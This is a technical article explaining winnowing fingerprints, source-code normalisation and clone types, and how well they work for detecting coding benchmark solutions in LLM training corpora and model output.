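# Winnowing fingerprints of source code and the detection of contaminated coding benchmarks

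## Copied code, coding benchmarks and contamination

Winnowing is a method for finding copied passages in large collections of text or program code. It reduces each document to a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, and any two documents with a long enough passage in common always share at least one fingerprint. Teachers know it through MOSS, which compares students' programs and lists suspiciously similar pairs. Programming contest organisers need the same kind of check.

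Large language models have created a possible second use for fingerprints. Developers test how well a model programs with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. They also train the model on code from the public internet, which contains many of those answers. If the training data included an answer, the model's score overstates how well it can solve new problems. Whether fingerprints can reveal this depends on which code an investigator compares.

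### Contest problems and benchmark tasks

A programming contest gives every entrant the same problem statement, which describes the input, the output and the limits on time and memory. Entrants submit a complete program, and the organisers' server runs it on mostly hidden tests. The organisers also have at least one correct program of their own, called the reference solution.

Some benchmarks reuse contest problems directly. Others ask for much less code. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers released in 2021, has 164 Python problems, each asking for a single function. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe its parts: a function signature, a short description called a docstring, a body, and on average 7.7 tests. An invented task in the same style looks like this:

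```python
# Prompt
def largest_gap(nums):
    """Return the largest difference between neighbouring numbers.
    >>> largest_gap([3, 8, 6])
    5
    """

# Reference solution (the body)
    best = 0
    for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]):
        best = max(best, abs(b - a))
    return best

# Tests
assert largest_gap([3, 8, 6]) == 5
assert largest_gap([1, -4, -4]) == 5
assert largest_gap([7]) == 0
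```

The model gets the prompt and has to write the function body. Real tasks can be even shorter. *PythonSaga* (2024) reprints one full HumanEval record, in which the task is to return the length of a string and the reference solution is `return len(string)`. HumanEval is still used, for instance in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

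An answer counts as right only if it passes the tests. Chen and colleagues rejected the older practice of scoring programs by their resemblance to the reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. They also checked BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words, and found that correct and incorrect programs often scored alike. With tests, a model can earn full marks for code that looks nothing like the reference solution, which is fair to the model but makes it harder to tell later whether it copied.

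SWE-bench, from 2023, uses larger tasks. Each one starts from a resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the fix that the developers wrote.

### How solutions get into training data

A training corpus is the material from which a model learns. Most of the code in such corpora comes from public repositories, the online folders in which programmers keep their projects. A current example is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a copy of 224 million repositories on GitHub, the largest host of such projects. Its index lists 43.9 billion files, but it omits the contents of 28.3 billion of them, mainly binary files, very large files and files in no recognised language. The rest total more than 110 terabytes. The non-profit archive Software Heritage (2026) holds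 over 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects.

Benchmark answers can end up in such a corpus by accident. People post their contest solutions on GitHub, and Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because they had found more than ten public repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a large contest site. Writing new problems helps only for a while, since users repost and discuss a benchmark once it is out. SWE-bench lacked even this temporary protection because its tasks come from existing repositories, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many companies train on them. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds that benchmarks and the datasets for later stages of training often draw on the same tutorials and competitions.

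Some corpus builders try to remove benchmark solutions from their data, a step called decontamination. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a corpus whose builders removed the SWE-bench repositories and their copies, as well as files with solutions from HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and MBPP (a benchmark of 974 short Python problems). Other builders leave decontamination to whoever trains the model. Hugging Face's list of cleaning steps for the training version of The Stack v3 includes filters for licences, near-duplicate files, poor quality and personal data, but no search for benchmark solutions.

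### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions, exact or equivalent, in a model's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item an exact duplicate if it contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting, and a semantic duplicate if it looks different but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a likely semantic duplicate in the training set KodCode, where one problem is nearly the same as HumanEval task 117 but has a solution with different code.

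The breadth of the definition is a matter of judgement. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training problem that is more general than the test problem, if the same algorithm solves both. Di and colleagues discard trivial tasks such as sums and simple list operations, arguing that these appear in every textbook and their presence is weak evidence of leakage. Under that rule, the string-length task would probably not count, no matter how many copies of its answer a corpus held.

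Contamination is a property of the data, whereas memorisation means that a model reproduces particular training content that it would not have produced without seeing it. Testing for memorisation therefore calls for a comparison with the same model trained without the item, which usually does not exist. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two models that are as similar as possible, a target that has trained on a given function and a reference that has not. The reference is often an earlier saved version of the target. Both models get the same opening lines. If both then produce the function, the code is probably predictable, or the reference model met something like it elsewhere. If only the target produces it, that counts as memorisation.

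Meeus and colleagues apply the test to behaviour as well as text. They run the original function and the model's version on the same inputs and compare the results, so they can detect when a model has rewritten a training function but kept its logic.

A model can be contaminated without having memorised anything in this sense. OpenAI compares such a model to a student who saw the exam questions and answers beforehand and does better as a result, even without having learned them by heart.

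### Four types of clone

Software engineers call two similar pieces of code clones, and they sort clones into four types by how the pieces differ. The definitions here follow Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, and *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) still uses the same four. The starting point is the function from the task above, without its docstring:

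```python
def largest_gap(nums):
    best = 0
    for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]):
        best = max(best, abs(b - a))
    return best
```

A type 1 clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments.

```python
def largest_gap( nums ):
    best = 0    # nothing seen yet

    for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]):
        best = max(best, abs(b-a))
    return best
```

In a type 2 clone the names or the literal values, such as numbers, may differ too.

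```python
def max_jump(series):
    top = 0
    for x, y in zip(series, series[1:]):
        top = max(top, abs(y - x))
    return top
```

A type 3 clone has had whole statements added, removed or changed.

```python
def max_jump(series):
    if len(series) < 2:
        return 0
    top = 0
    for x, y in zip(series, series[1:]):
        jump = abs(y - x)
        top = max(top, jump)
    return top
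```

A type 4 clone does the same job with different code, in this case by calling itself on a shorter list.

```python
def largest_gap(nums):
    if len(nums) < 2:
        return 0
    rest = largest_gap(nums[1:])
    return max(rest, abs(nums[0] - nums[1]))
```

Type 1 and 2 clones are sharply defined, but Svajlenko and Roy note that researchers disagree about how much of the original must survive in a type 3 clone and how closely the behaviour of a type 4 pair must match.

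The types describe how two pieces of code differ, but not why they are alike. Clones can come from copying, but also from common habits of style and the limits of a programming language. Shorter pieces of code are more likely to match by coincidence, so clone detectors usually ignore code below a minimum size. Svajlenko and Roy give typical minimums of 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens, where a token is a single name, number, operator or bracket. The function above has five lines and about 40 tokens, and the body of HumanEval's string-length solution has five tokens.

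### Three comparisons

An investigator who suspects contamination can compare any two of three kinds of code: the benchmark's reference solutions, the training corpus and the model's output. Each comparison tests for something different.

| Comparison | Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution against corpus | Was the solution there to be learned? | The benchmark and the corpus |
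| Model output against corpus | Where might this output come from? | Access to the model and the corpus |
| Model output against reference solution | Does the model return the known answer? | Access to the model and the benchmark |

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP with two open corpora and found close matches for part of each benchmark. They scored similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and also with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, which ignores the names used in the code. The two scores can differ greatly. A near-copy of one MBPP solution, with almost every line commented out, scored 91 out of 100 on edits and 0 on Dolos, because Dolos compares only working code.

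A match like this shows that similar code was available to the model, provided that the developers did train on that version of the corpus. It does not show that the model learned from that code, or even that the code's author was working on the same problem. For another MBPP task, checking whether all the numbers in a list are different, the corpus contained a function called `is_simple` that scored 93 on Dolos but was written for graphs. Short matches are even weaker evidence. In *CIDR* (2026), most files that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution seemed to contain only common idioms. Finding no match does not rule out contamination either, since one task can have many correct solutions with little code in common.

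Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use the term provenance tracking for comparing a model's output with the corpus to produce a list of candidate sources. They distinguish this from an audit of memorisation, because a resemblance may have other causes, and from a finding of plagiarism, which also depends on factors such as attribution and licences. They limit their search to clones of types 1 and 2. More heavily rewritten output might derive from one file or generalise over many, so it may have no single correct source.

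Most leading developers keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders can only compare a model's output with the reference solution. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with its own GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, another model spent up to 15 turns trying to elicit information about it from the model being tested. All three tested models reproduced parts of some tasks or reference solutions. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini was given little more than a task's ID and returned the task description and the exact code change. OpenAI used a separate model to check that the questioning model had not leaked the answer.

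Details like these are persuasive because the problem does not require them. Two programmers may well write the same repair, but they are unlikely to write the same comment above it. Even so, an outsider cannot tell from the match whether the model learned the patch from a copy of the benchmark or from the project's own repository. A match on an answer as short as `return len(string)` provides almost no evidence, because any competent programmer would write the same thing. A failure to match also proves little, since the model may have learned the solution and returned it as a type 3 or type 4 clone.

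Outsiders can also study scores instead of code. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* found that the success of GPT models on Codeforces and Project Euler problems varied with the problems' release dates and their popularity on GitHub. This is strong evidence of contamination across a whole set of problems, but it does not identify which solutions a model had seen.

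Checking contest submissions for copying is easier than any of these investigations. All the submissions answer one problem, the organisers hold every one of them, and a person hiding a copy may rename variables or reorder statements. Investigators checking for contamination start with a few short solutions. They have to find them among billions of files, some of which will resemble a five-line function by chance, or recognise them in the output of a model that routinely renames and restructures code. The central question is whether a method built for contests still yields usable evidence under those conditions.

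## Normalising source code before comparison

Winnowing finds exact matches. Apart from rare hash collisions, two programs share a fingerprint only if they have a run of k characters or tokens in common, and changing a single name inside that run breaks the match. A copier could therefore defeat the method by renaming variables. To counter this, copy detectors begin by normalising every program, which means rewriting it in a common form that omits details such as variable names.

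In *Winnowing*, the 2003 paper that introduced the method, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken note that every copy detector they know of normalises documents in essentially the same way, with a first pass over the data. What the pass removes depends on the type of document. Removing spaces, punctuation and capitals may be enough for English text, but variable names must also be removed from programs.

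### Splitting a program into tokens

The normaliser first deletes comments and spacing, which makes type 1 clones identical. In Python, indentation marks where a block ends, and the language's own tokeniser keeps that information by turning each change of indentation into a token.

Next, a program called a lexer splits the remaining text into tokens. It needs rules for what names, numbers and operators look like in the language, but not for how statements fit together. Copydetect, an open-source winnowing tool, uses a lexer called Pygments, which covers more than 500 languages. Winnowing also works on single characters, but tokens give long and short variable names equal weight.

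The following invented contest solution reads a list of daily prices and prints the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one:

```python
n = int(input())
prices = list(map(int, input().split()))
low = prices[0]
best = 0
for i in range(1, n):
    gain = prices[i] - low
    if gain > best:
        best = gain
    low = min(low, prices[i])
print(best)
```

Someone copies it and changes every name:

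```python
count = int(input())
values = list(map(int, input().split()))
smallest = values[0]
answer = 0
for j in range(1, count):
    diff = values[j] - smallest
    if diff > answer:
        answer = diff
    smallest = min(smallest, values[j])
print(answer)
```

A lexer turns the original into these tokens, shown here one statement to a line and without the tokens for line ends and indentation:

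```
n = int ( input ( ) )
prices = list ( map ( int , input ( ) . split ( ) ) )
low = prices [ 0 ]
best = 0
for i in range ( 1 , n ) :
gain = prices [ i ] - low
if gain > best :
best = gain
low = min ( low , prices [ i ] )
print ( best )
```

The copy gives:

```
count = int ( input ( ) )
values = list ( map ( int , input ( ) . split ( ) ) )
smallest = values [ 0 ]
answer = 0
for j in range ( 1 , count ) :
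diff = values [ j ] - smallest
if diff > answer :
answer = diff
smallest = min ( smallest , values [ j ] )
print ( answer )
```

Each sequence has 75 tokens, and only 20 of them differ. But those 20 are spread through the whole program, so the matching runs between them are short. The longest is 16 tokens, all from the line that reads the input, and many solutions to other problems also contain that line. With k set to 17 or more, the copy shares no k-gram with the original.

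### Replacing names and numbers

The simplest remedy is to replace every name that the programmer chose with one constant, here `V`, and every number with another, `N`. Keywords, operators and Python's built-in functions stay as they are. Both programs then produce the same sequence:

```
V = int ( input ( ) )
V = list ( map ( int , input ( ) . split ( ) ) )
V = V [ N ]
V = N
for V in range ( N , V ) :
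V = V [ V ] - V
if V > V :
V = V
V = min ( V , V [ V ] )
print ( V )
```

All 75 tokens now agree, as does every k-gram for any k, so renaming no longer hides the match. However, the sequence no longer records which variable is which. The original contains `if gain > best: best = gain`, which saves a new record. A program with `if gain > best: gain = best` would instead reduce the gain to the old record, but both lines become `if V > V : V = V`.

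### Parameterised matching

An older technique, parameterised matching, avoids this loss. Baker's 1995 paper *On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems* describes a program called dup that uses it. Two pieces of code are a parameterised match if a one-to-one renaming of parameters turns one into the other. Parameters here include variable names and constants, but not keywords such as `while`.

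To test for such a match, dup replaces the first occurrence of each parameter with 0 and every later occurrence with its distance from the previous one. Baker's example is the string `axybxay`, in which x and y are parameters and a and b are not. It becomes `a00b3a4`, because the second x comes three places after the first and the second y four places after the first. Two strings are a parameterised match exactly when their encodings are equal. Applied to the tokens of the price example, the encoding accepts the renamed copy and rejects the program that does something else:

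| Code | Encoding |
|---|---|
| `if gain > best : best = gain` | `if 0 > 0 : 2 = 6` |
| `if diff > answer : answer = diff` | `if 0 > 0 : 2 = 6` |
| `if gain > best : gain = best` | `if 0 > 0 : 4 = 4` |

Baker found that exact matches of at least 15 lines covered 24% of the code in one 1,761-line file from a production system. Parameterised matches, which ignore names in this consistent way, covered 85%.

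The encoding is awkward to combine with k-grams because it depends on where the k-gram starts. If a k-gram begins after the first x, the next x has no earlier x to refer to and must be encoded as 0. Early versions of MOSS used a similar technique, but Schleimer and colleagues found that replacing all the parameters with a single constant and raising k by 1 worked just as well. The longer k-gram apparently makes up for the information lost by using a constant. They report this as experience with MOSS and give no measurements.

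Ducasse, Nierstrasz and Rieger (2005), in *On the effectiveness of clone detection by string matching*, ran a simple line-by-line clone detector on two existing programs, WELTAB and COOK, replacing names and literal values with constants. Consistent renaming could not explain 3.8% of the reported clones in WELTAB and 9.6% in COOK, so Baker's stricter rule, which requires consistent renaming, would have removed fewer than one in ten. It would also have removed some real clones. In a reference set of clones that another researcher had confirmed by hand, about 20% had inconsistent names.

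That supports the choice made for MOSS, at least for programs of the size these tools usually handle. The trade-off is less clearly justified for a benchmark solution of 40 tokens, because such a short program has few other features to distinguish it from similar programs, and every increase in k leaves fewer k-grams to compare.

### How MOSS, JPlag and Dolos normalise

MOSS has a separate front end for each document format. The front end removes features that should not distinguish two documents and outputs a string in a standard form. The fingerprinting code contains nothing specific to any programming language, so new languages are easy to add. Schleimer and colleagues give examples of what a front end might remove, such as variable names, but do not publish the rules for each language.

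JPlag, another widely used plagiarism detector, goes further and replaces whole constructs with token classes. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, describe the version of 2002. For Java it parses the program, which means working out its grammatical structure, and emits tokens such as these:

| Java source | JPlag tokens |
|---|---|
| `int count = 0;` | `VAR_DEF`, `ASSIGN` |
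| `while (System.in.read() != -1)` | `APPLY`, `BEGIN_WHILE` |
| `count++;` | `ASSIGN`, `END_WHILE` |

In JPlag, `APPLY` stands for any method call. The default token set drops names, comments and literal values, along with the operators and operands inside an expression, so an assignment is just `ASSIGN` whatever it assigns. The tokens also add some information that the plain text lacks. For example, the bracket that opens a method becomes `BEGIN_METHOD`, which cannot match the bracket that opens a loop. JPlag compares the token sequences pair by pair instead of winnowing them. It uses an existing algorithm, Greedy String Tiling, which tries to cover as much of one sequence as possible with runs taken from the other.

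Dolos combines parsing with winnowing. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, explain that it uses tree-sitter, a family of parsers for more than 130 languages, to build a syntax tree, in which each construct contains its parts. Dolos masks names, comments and the contents of strings, writes the tree out as a sequence and winnows the result. *Measuring code similarity*, a blog post by an engineer who used Dolos to check coding tests, shows the format of that sequence. In this format, the function `def gap(a, b): return a - b` becomes:

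```
( function_definition ( identifier )
( parameters ( identifier ) ( identifier ) )
( block ( return_statement
( binary_operator ( identifier ) ( identifier ) ) ) ) )
```

The brackets preserve the nesting, but the minus sign has disappeared, so a function that returned `a + b` would produce the same sequence. The names of built-in functions disappear too, so `min(a, b)` looks the same as `max(a, b)`.

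The brackets also count as tokens. The function has 12 plain tokens but 30 in this format. Dolos's default k is 23, according to the same post, so one k-gram doesn't cover even this small function. A k-gram of 23 plain tokens would cover about a third of the price program. Values of k from different tools are therefore not comparable.

### Changes that normalisation does not undo

Renaming leaves the order and the kind of the tokens alone. A more determined copyist can change those as well, for instance by turning the `for` loop of the price program into a `while` loop, swapping two statements that do not depend on each other, and moving part of the work into a helper function:

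```python
def better(diff, answer):
    if diff > answer:
        return diff
    return answer

count = int(input())
values = list(map(int, input().split()))
answer = 0
smallest = values[0]
j = 1
while j < count:
    diff = values[j] - smallest
    answer = better(diff, answer)
    smallest = min(smallest, values[j])
    j += 1
print(answer)
```

The table compares the normalised tokens of the original with those of the renamed copy after each of the three changes, taken one at a time. `V` and `N` have the same meanings as before.

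| Change | Only in the original | Only in the copy | Matching runs, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two statements before the loop | `V [ N ] V = N` | `N V = V [ N ]` | 27 and 41 |
| Replace `for` with `while` | `for V in range ( N , V )` | `V = N while V < V` before the loop body, `V += N` after it | 34, 28 and 4 |
| Extract the helper | `if V > V : V = V` | `V = V ( V , V )` and the new function | 52 and 15 |

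Any one of the three changes alone leaves long matching runs intact, so winnowing with a moderate guarantee threshold would still find the copy. With all three changes, the longest matching run is 27 tokens, 25 of them in code that only reads the input, and no other run is longer than 11 tokens.

The result depends on the token set. JPlag's default token sequence would be the same after the swap, since both statements are plain assignments, but it would still differ between a `for` loop and a `while` loop.

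Prechelt and colleagues counted how often such tricks worked against JPlag. Volunteers made most of the disguised copies by altering a program from a web page to fool a plagiarism detector. Changing names had no effect in any of 44 attempts. Replacing one kind of loop with another broke the match at that point in all 8 cases, reordering independent statements did so in 6 of 8, and moving code into or out of methods did so in 16 of 20.

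Even so, JPlag caught most of the copies, because a long program still matches in many other places. Prechelt and colleagues note that in a very short program, one broken match may be enough to hide the copying. Most solutions in HumanEval and MBPP are that short.

Newer methods try to undo restructuring before comparing programs. Sağlam, Brödel and Schmid use a program dependence graph, which records the statements that each statement relies on. Two independent statements have no link in this graph, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. JPlag now has an option to normalise its tokens for languages including Java. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and Sağlam, 2025) addresses refactoring more generally, with a graph that combines the syntax tree with control and data flow. All of these methods require a deeper analysis of each program than a lexer provides, and the extra computation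 is minor for a class of 200 students but substantial for billions of files.

### The cost of erasing more

Every detail that a normaliser removes makes disguised copies look more alike, but it also makes unrelated programs look more alike. Ducasse and colleagues measured both effects by running their detector at six levels of normalisation, from none to replacing all names and literal values. They used recall, the share of real clones that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are real clones.

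In WELTAB, full normalisation raised recall from 78% to 95% and lowered precision from 94% to 70%. In COOK, recall for renamed clones rose from 63% to 88%, but overall precision fell from 42% to 11.5%. COOK's layout added to the false matches because its programmers often put each function argument on a separate line, and these lines become identical after normalisation, so a detector that compares line by line matches them. A token-based tool would avoid this problem.

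When Ducasse and colleagues replaced function names as well as variable names, recall did not improve in WELTAB and rose by about 1.3% in COOK, while precision fell by 2.5 to 3% in both. They advise keeping function names. Dolos masks them, which removes most of what could identify a benchmark solution that consists of little more than a call to `sorted` or `max`.

Normalisation can also destroy the best evidence of copying. Zeidman (2004), who wrote a rival commercial tool, makes this objection to MOSS and JPlag in *Detecting Source-Code Plagiarism*. Zeidman cites a court case between two software companies, Cadence and Avant!. Avant! appeared to have rewritten sections of the code, but the comments still contained the same consistent misspellings as Cadence's. A tool that deletes comments would have missed these misspellings. It would also miss the comment from a SWE-bench patch that Claude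 quoted word for word in OpenAI's test.

Normalisation can discard evidence of copying, but the original programs still contain it. Fingerprints are usually stored with their positions, so an investigator can use normalised code to find a match and then check the original text of both programs for shared names, comments and mistakes.

### Contamination checks without normalisation

Many checks for benchmark contamination skip normalisation. They search for shared strings in the raw text, or for shared runs of subword tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input. Renaming a variable changes both the text and the subword tokens, so it breaks up the matches between a solution and its renamed copy, as it did with the price program before normalisation.

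The builders of The Stack, an earlier version of the corpus described above, removed MBPP and HumanEval solutions by string matching. Riddell and colleagues still found traces of both benchmarks in it. They do not report how many of the remaining copies had renamed identifiers, so renaming is only one possible reason string matching missed them.

Their own search had a similar gap. Running Dolos on the whole corpus would have taken too much computing time, so they first ranked passages by edit distance on the raw text and ran Dolos on only the 500 closest to each solution. Edit distance tolerates some renaming, and the graph function `is_simple` still scored 79 out of 100 despite its different names. But a copy with much longer names or a new layout could fall outside the top 500 and never reach Dolos. Closing that gap requires normalising the corpus before the first search and storing the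 result in a form small enough to look up.

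## Hashing k-grams and choosing fingerprints

After normalisation, each program is a sequence of tokens, and a copied passage is a run of tokens that also occurs in another program. Comparing every pair of programs directly would take far too long in a large collection, so fingerprinting builds an index instead. It converts every k-gram in a program into a number called a hash and keeps some of these hashes as fingerprints. The index lists the places where each fingerprint occurs, so programs that share a fingerprint appear under the same entry.

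A sequence of n tokens has n − k + 1 k-grams, almost as many as it has tokens. A useful hash takes at least four bytes and a character of ordinary text takes one, so, as Schleimer and colleagues point out, an index of all the hashes would be much larger than the documents. A fingerprinting method therefore needs a quick way to compute hashes and a rule for discarding most of them.

### The rolling hash

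Winnowing usually relies on a hash that Richard Karp and Michael Rabin devised for searching text. Every character or token has a number, and the k-gram c1 … ck stands for a k-digit number in some base b:

```
H(c1 … ck) = c1·b^(k−1) + c2·b^(k−2) + … + c(k−1)·b + ck
```

The next k-gram has lost c1 and gained c(k+1), and every symbol in between has moved up one place. The new hash therefore follows from the old one by subtracting the first term, multiplying by b and adding the new symbol:

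```
H(c2 … c(k+1)) = (H(c1 … ck) − c1·b^(k−1))·b + c(k+1)
```

With base 10 and k = 3, the first hash of the digit sequence 3 1 4 1 5 is 314. The next is (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141, and the one after that is (141 − 100) × 10 + 5 = 415.

Since b^(k−1) is a constant, each step takes two additions and two multiplications, however long the k-gram is. For large k, the numbers would become too big for a computer to handle quickly, so programs keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 2^64. The update rule still works on these remainders. With k-grams of about 50 characters, Schleimer and colleagues found that computing every 64-bit hash from scratch made fingerprinting more than four times slower.

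They also correct a weakness in the formula. The last symbol enters by simple addition, so it changes only a few of the lowest bits of the hash. Multiplying the whole hash by b once more spreads its influence:

```
H′(c2 … c(k+1)) = (H′(c1 … ck) − c1·b^k + c(k+1))·b
```

Thorough mixing matters because winnowing keeps the smallest hashes. Without the remainder step, H would rank k-grams alphabetically. *The Anti-Lexicographic SUS-Anchor* (Groot Koerkamp, 2026) explains that this order is poor for choosing fingerprints because if a k-gram beginning with AAAA ranks low, so does the next one, which begins with AAA, and a rule that prefers low ranks may keep both.

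Two different k-grams can also collide, meaning they have the same hash. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes in their main experiment, which produced nearly two billion of them. If all the k-grams had been different, the expected number of colliding pairs would have been about 0.1, compared with about 440 million for 32-bit hashes.

### Simple selection rules and their gaps

The simplest way to thin out the hashes is to keep every i-th one. If i is 50, the rule keeps the hashes at positions 0, 50, 100 and so on. If someone then adds one token at the top of the file, every k-gram moves along by one place, and the rule keeps the k-grams that used to be at positions 49, 99, 149 and so on. The two versions are almost identical, but they share no fingerprints unless the text repeats itself. A usable rule therefore can't depend on a k-gram's position in the file.

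Udi Manber's tool for finding similar files kept only the hashes divisible by a number p, a rule usually written as 0 mod p. The rule keeps one hash in p on average and treats a given k-gram the same way in every file. But the gap between consecutive fingerprints can be any length, and the rule misses any copied passage that falls inside a gap.

The gaps can be very long in practice. Schleimer and colleagues applied the rule to 500,000 web pages with p = 50 and found a run of 29,983 characters without a fingerprint, almost eight times the average amount of text on a page. If the hashes had been random, the chance of a run of 29,900 characters without one would have been less than 10^−260. Repetitive text caused the gap. A long string of zeros contains only one distinct k-gram, so either all of its hashes are divisible by p or none are.

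Nevin Heintze proposed keeping the n smallest hashes of each document, so that every document takes up the same space in the index. This works for finding near-copies of whole documents (resemblance), but is much less useful for finding a short document inside a long one (containment), because the n smallest hashes of a book will probably include none from a given paragraph. A benchmark solution pasted into a large source file would be just as hard to find.

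### Winnowing

Winnowing also keeps small hashes, but it chooses them from windows of w consecutive hashes. It slides the window along the sequence one hash at a time and keeps the smallest hash in each window, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their hashes, so they usually have the same minimum. Winnowing records that hash only once, normally with its position.

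```python
def winnow(hashes, w):
    fingerprints = []
    last = -1                     # position of the latest fingerprint
    for start in range(len(hashes) - w + 1):
        best = start
        for i in range(start, start + w):
            if hashes[i] <= hashes[best]:     # on a tie, move right
                best = i
        if best != last:
            fingerprints.append((hashes[best], best))
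            last = best
    return fingerprints
```

A simple version of winnowing examines all w hashes in every window. A faster one remembers the current minimum, compares it with each new hash, and rescans the window only when the old minimum leaves it. Schleimer and colleagues published C code for the faster version and later listed two bugs in it: an index could become negative, and the window began with placeholder values instead of real hashes. *Creating and Using Minimizer Sketches in Computational Genomics* (Zheng, Marçais and Kingsford, 2023) describes another fast version. It discards a hash as soon as a smaller one enters after it, because the earlier hash can no longer be the minimum. Its total running time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

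The example in the original paper uses the song line "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces, punctuation and capitals it becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`, which has 21 characters and so 17 k-grams for k = 5. The hash values are invented:

```
position   0      1      2      3      4      5      6      7      8
k-gram     adoru  dorun  orunr  runru  unrun  nrunr  runru  unrun  nruna
hash       77     74     42     17     98     50     17     98     8

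position   9      10     11     12     13     14     15     16
k-gram     runad  unado  nador  adoru  dorun  orunr  runru  unrun
hash       88     67     39     77     74     42     17     98
```

With w = 4 there are 14 windows:

| Window starts at | Hashes | Smallest (rightmost if tied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 74 42 17 | 17 at position 3 |
| 1 | 74 42 17 98 | 17 at position 3 |
| 2 | 42 17 98 50 | 17 at position 3 |
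| 3 | 17 98 50 17 | 17 at position 6 |
| 4 | 98 50 17 98 | 17 at position 6 |
| 5 | 50 17 98 8 | 8 at position 8 |
| 6 | 17 98 8 88 | 8 at position 8 |
| 7 | 98 8 88 67 | 8 at position 8 |
| 8 | 8 88 67 39 | 8 at position 8 |
| 9 | 88 67 39 77 | 39 at position 11 |
| 10 | 67 39 77 74 | 39 at position 11 |
| 11 | 39 77 74 42 | 39 at position 11 |
| 12 | 77 74 42 17 | 17 at position 15 |
| 13 | 74 42 17 98 | 17 at position 15 |

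The fingerprints are 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 4 (the 0 mod 4 rule) would select just 8 and 88, and the first 12 characters, `adorunrunrun`, would have no fingerprint.

### The guarantee

Winnowing finds every shared run of at least t = w + k − 1 tokens. A run of length t contains t − k + 1 = w consecutive k-grams, which fill one complete window. That window has the same hashes in both documents, and winnowing chooses based only on those hashes, so it keeps the same one in both. In the song line, the nine characters `adorunrun` occur twice, which is longer than t = 8. Both occurrences include the window 77 74 42 17, and winnowing keeps the 17, at positions 3 and 15.

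The proof requires only that the choice of hash depend on the contents of the window. Schleimer and colleagues call any such method a local algorithm, and all local algorithms give the same guarantee. Keeping every 50th hash also takes one hash from every window of 50, but that choice depends on position in the file, so the proof does not apply.

If a shared run has at least k tokens but fewer than t, winnowing may or may not find it.

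The guarantee does not help with very short programs. A program of fewer than t tokens has no complete window, so the code above returns nothing for it. An implementation could keep the smallest hash anyway, but a program of fewer than k tokens has no hashes to keep. HumanEval's string-length solution, for example, has none for any k above 5.

The window size can also differ between indexing and searching. If the index uses a window of w and a search uses a larger one, every fingerprint the search selects would also be selected with the smaller window, because the minimum hash in a long window is also the minimum in any shorter window inside it that contains that hash. The search then needs fewer look-ups, but the guarantee threshold is longer.

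### How many hashes winnowing keeps

The density of a selection rule is the average share of hashes that it keeps. Schleimer and colleagues calculate winnowing's density assuming that the hashes are independent random numbers with no ties.

Two neighbouring windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the smallest of these is equally likely to be in any of the w + 1 places. If it is at the far left, it belongs only to the first window, and winnowing has to choose a new minimum for the second. If it is at the far right, it has just entered and becomes a new fingerprint. Anywhere else, it is the minimum of both windows, and the second adds nothing. Winnowing never goes back to an earlier position, so a choice that differs from the last one is always new. The second window therefore adds a fingerprint in two cases out of w + 1, and the density is

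```
d = 2 / (w + 1)
```

For w = 100, winnowing's density is 2/101, just under 2%. A 0 mod p rule of the same density would leave 13.5% of passages of length t without a fingerprint, even on random data. Schleimer and colleagues also consider a modified version of that rule. Once a gap reaches w hashes, it keeps every hash until the next one divisible by p. This gives the same guarantee as winnowing, but the density is at least (1 + ln w)/w, which is 5.6% for w = 100.

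The same assumptions give the probability of detecting a shared run that is too short for the guarantee. For a given k-gram, let v be the probability that a random hash is larger than the k-gram's hash. Winnowing keeps the k-gram if it and the larger hashes on either side form an unbroken run of at least w hashes, which happens with probability v^w + w·v^(w−1)·(1 − v). Averaged over all values of v, this is 2/(w + 1), as before. If two otherwise unrelated programs share exactly this one k-gram, the probability that winnowing keeps it in both is the average of the squared probability, (5w − 2)/(4w² − 1). This is 29% for w = 4 and 1.2% for w = 100. A large window saves space but makes winnowing unlikely to detect matches with lengths between k and t.

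### Tests on web pages

Schleimer and colleagues tested the formula with k = 50 and w = 100, which gives an expected density of 0.019802. They measured 0.019902 on 8 megabytes of random text. On the 500,000 web pages, winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, a density of 0.019855. The formula is therefore accurate on average even for web pages, whose text is far from random.

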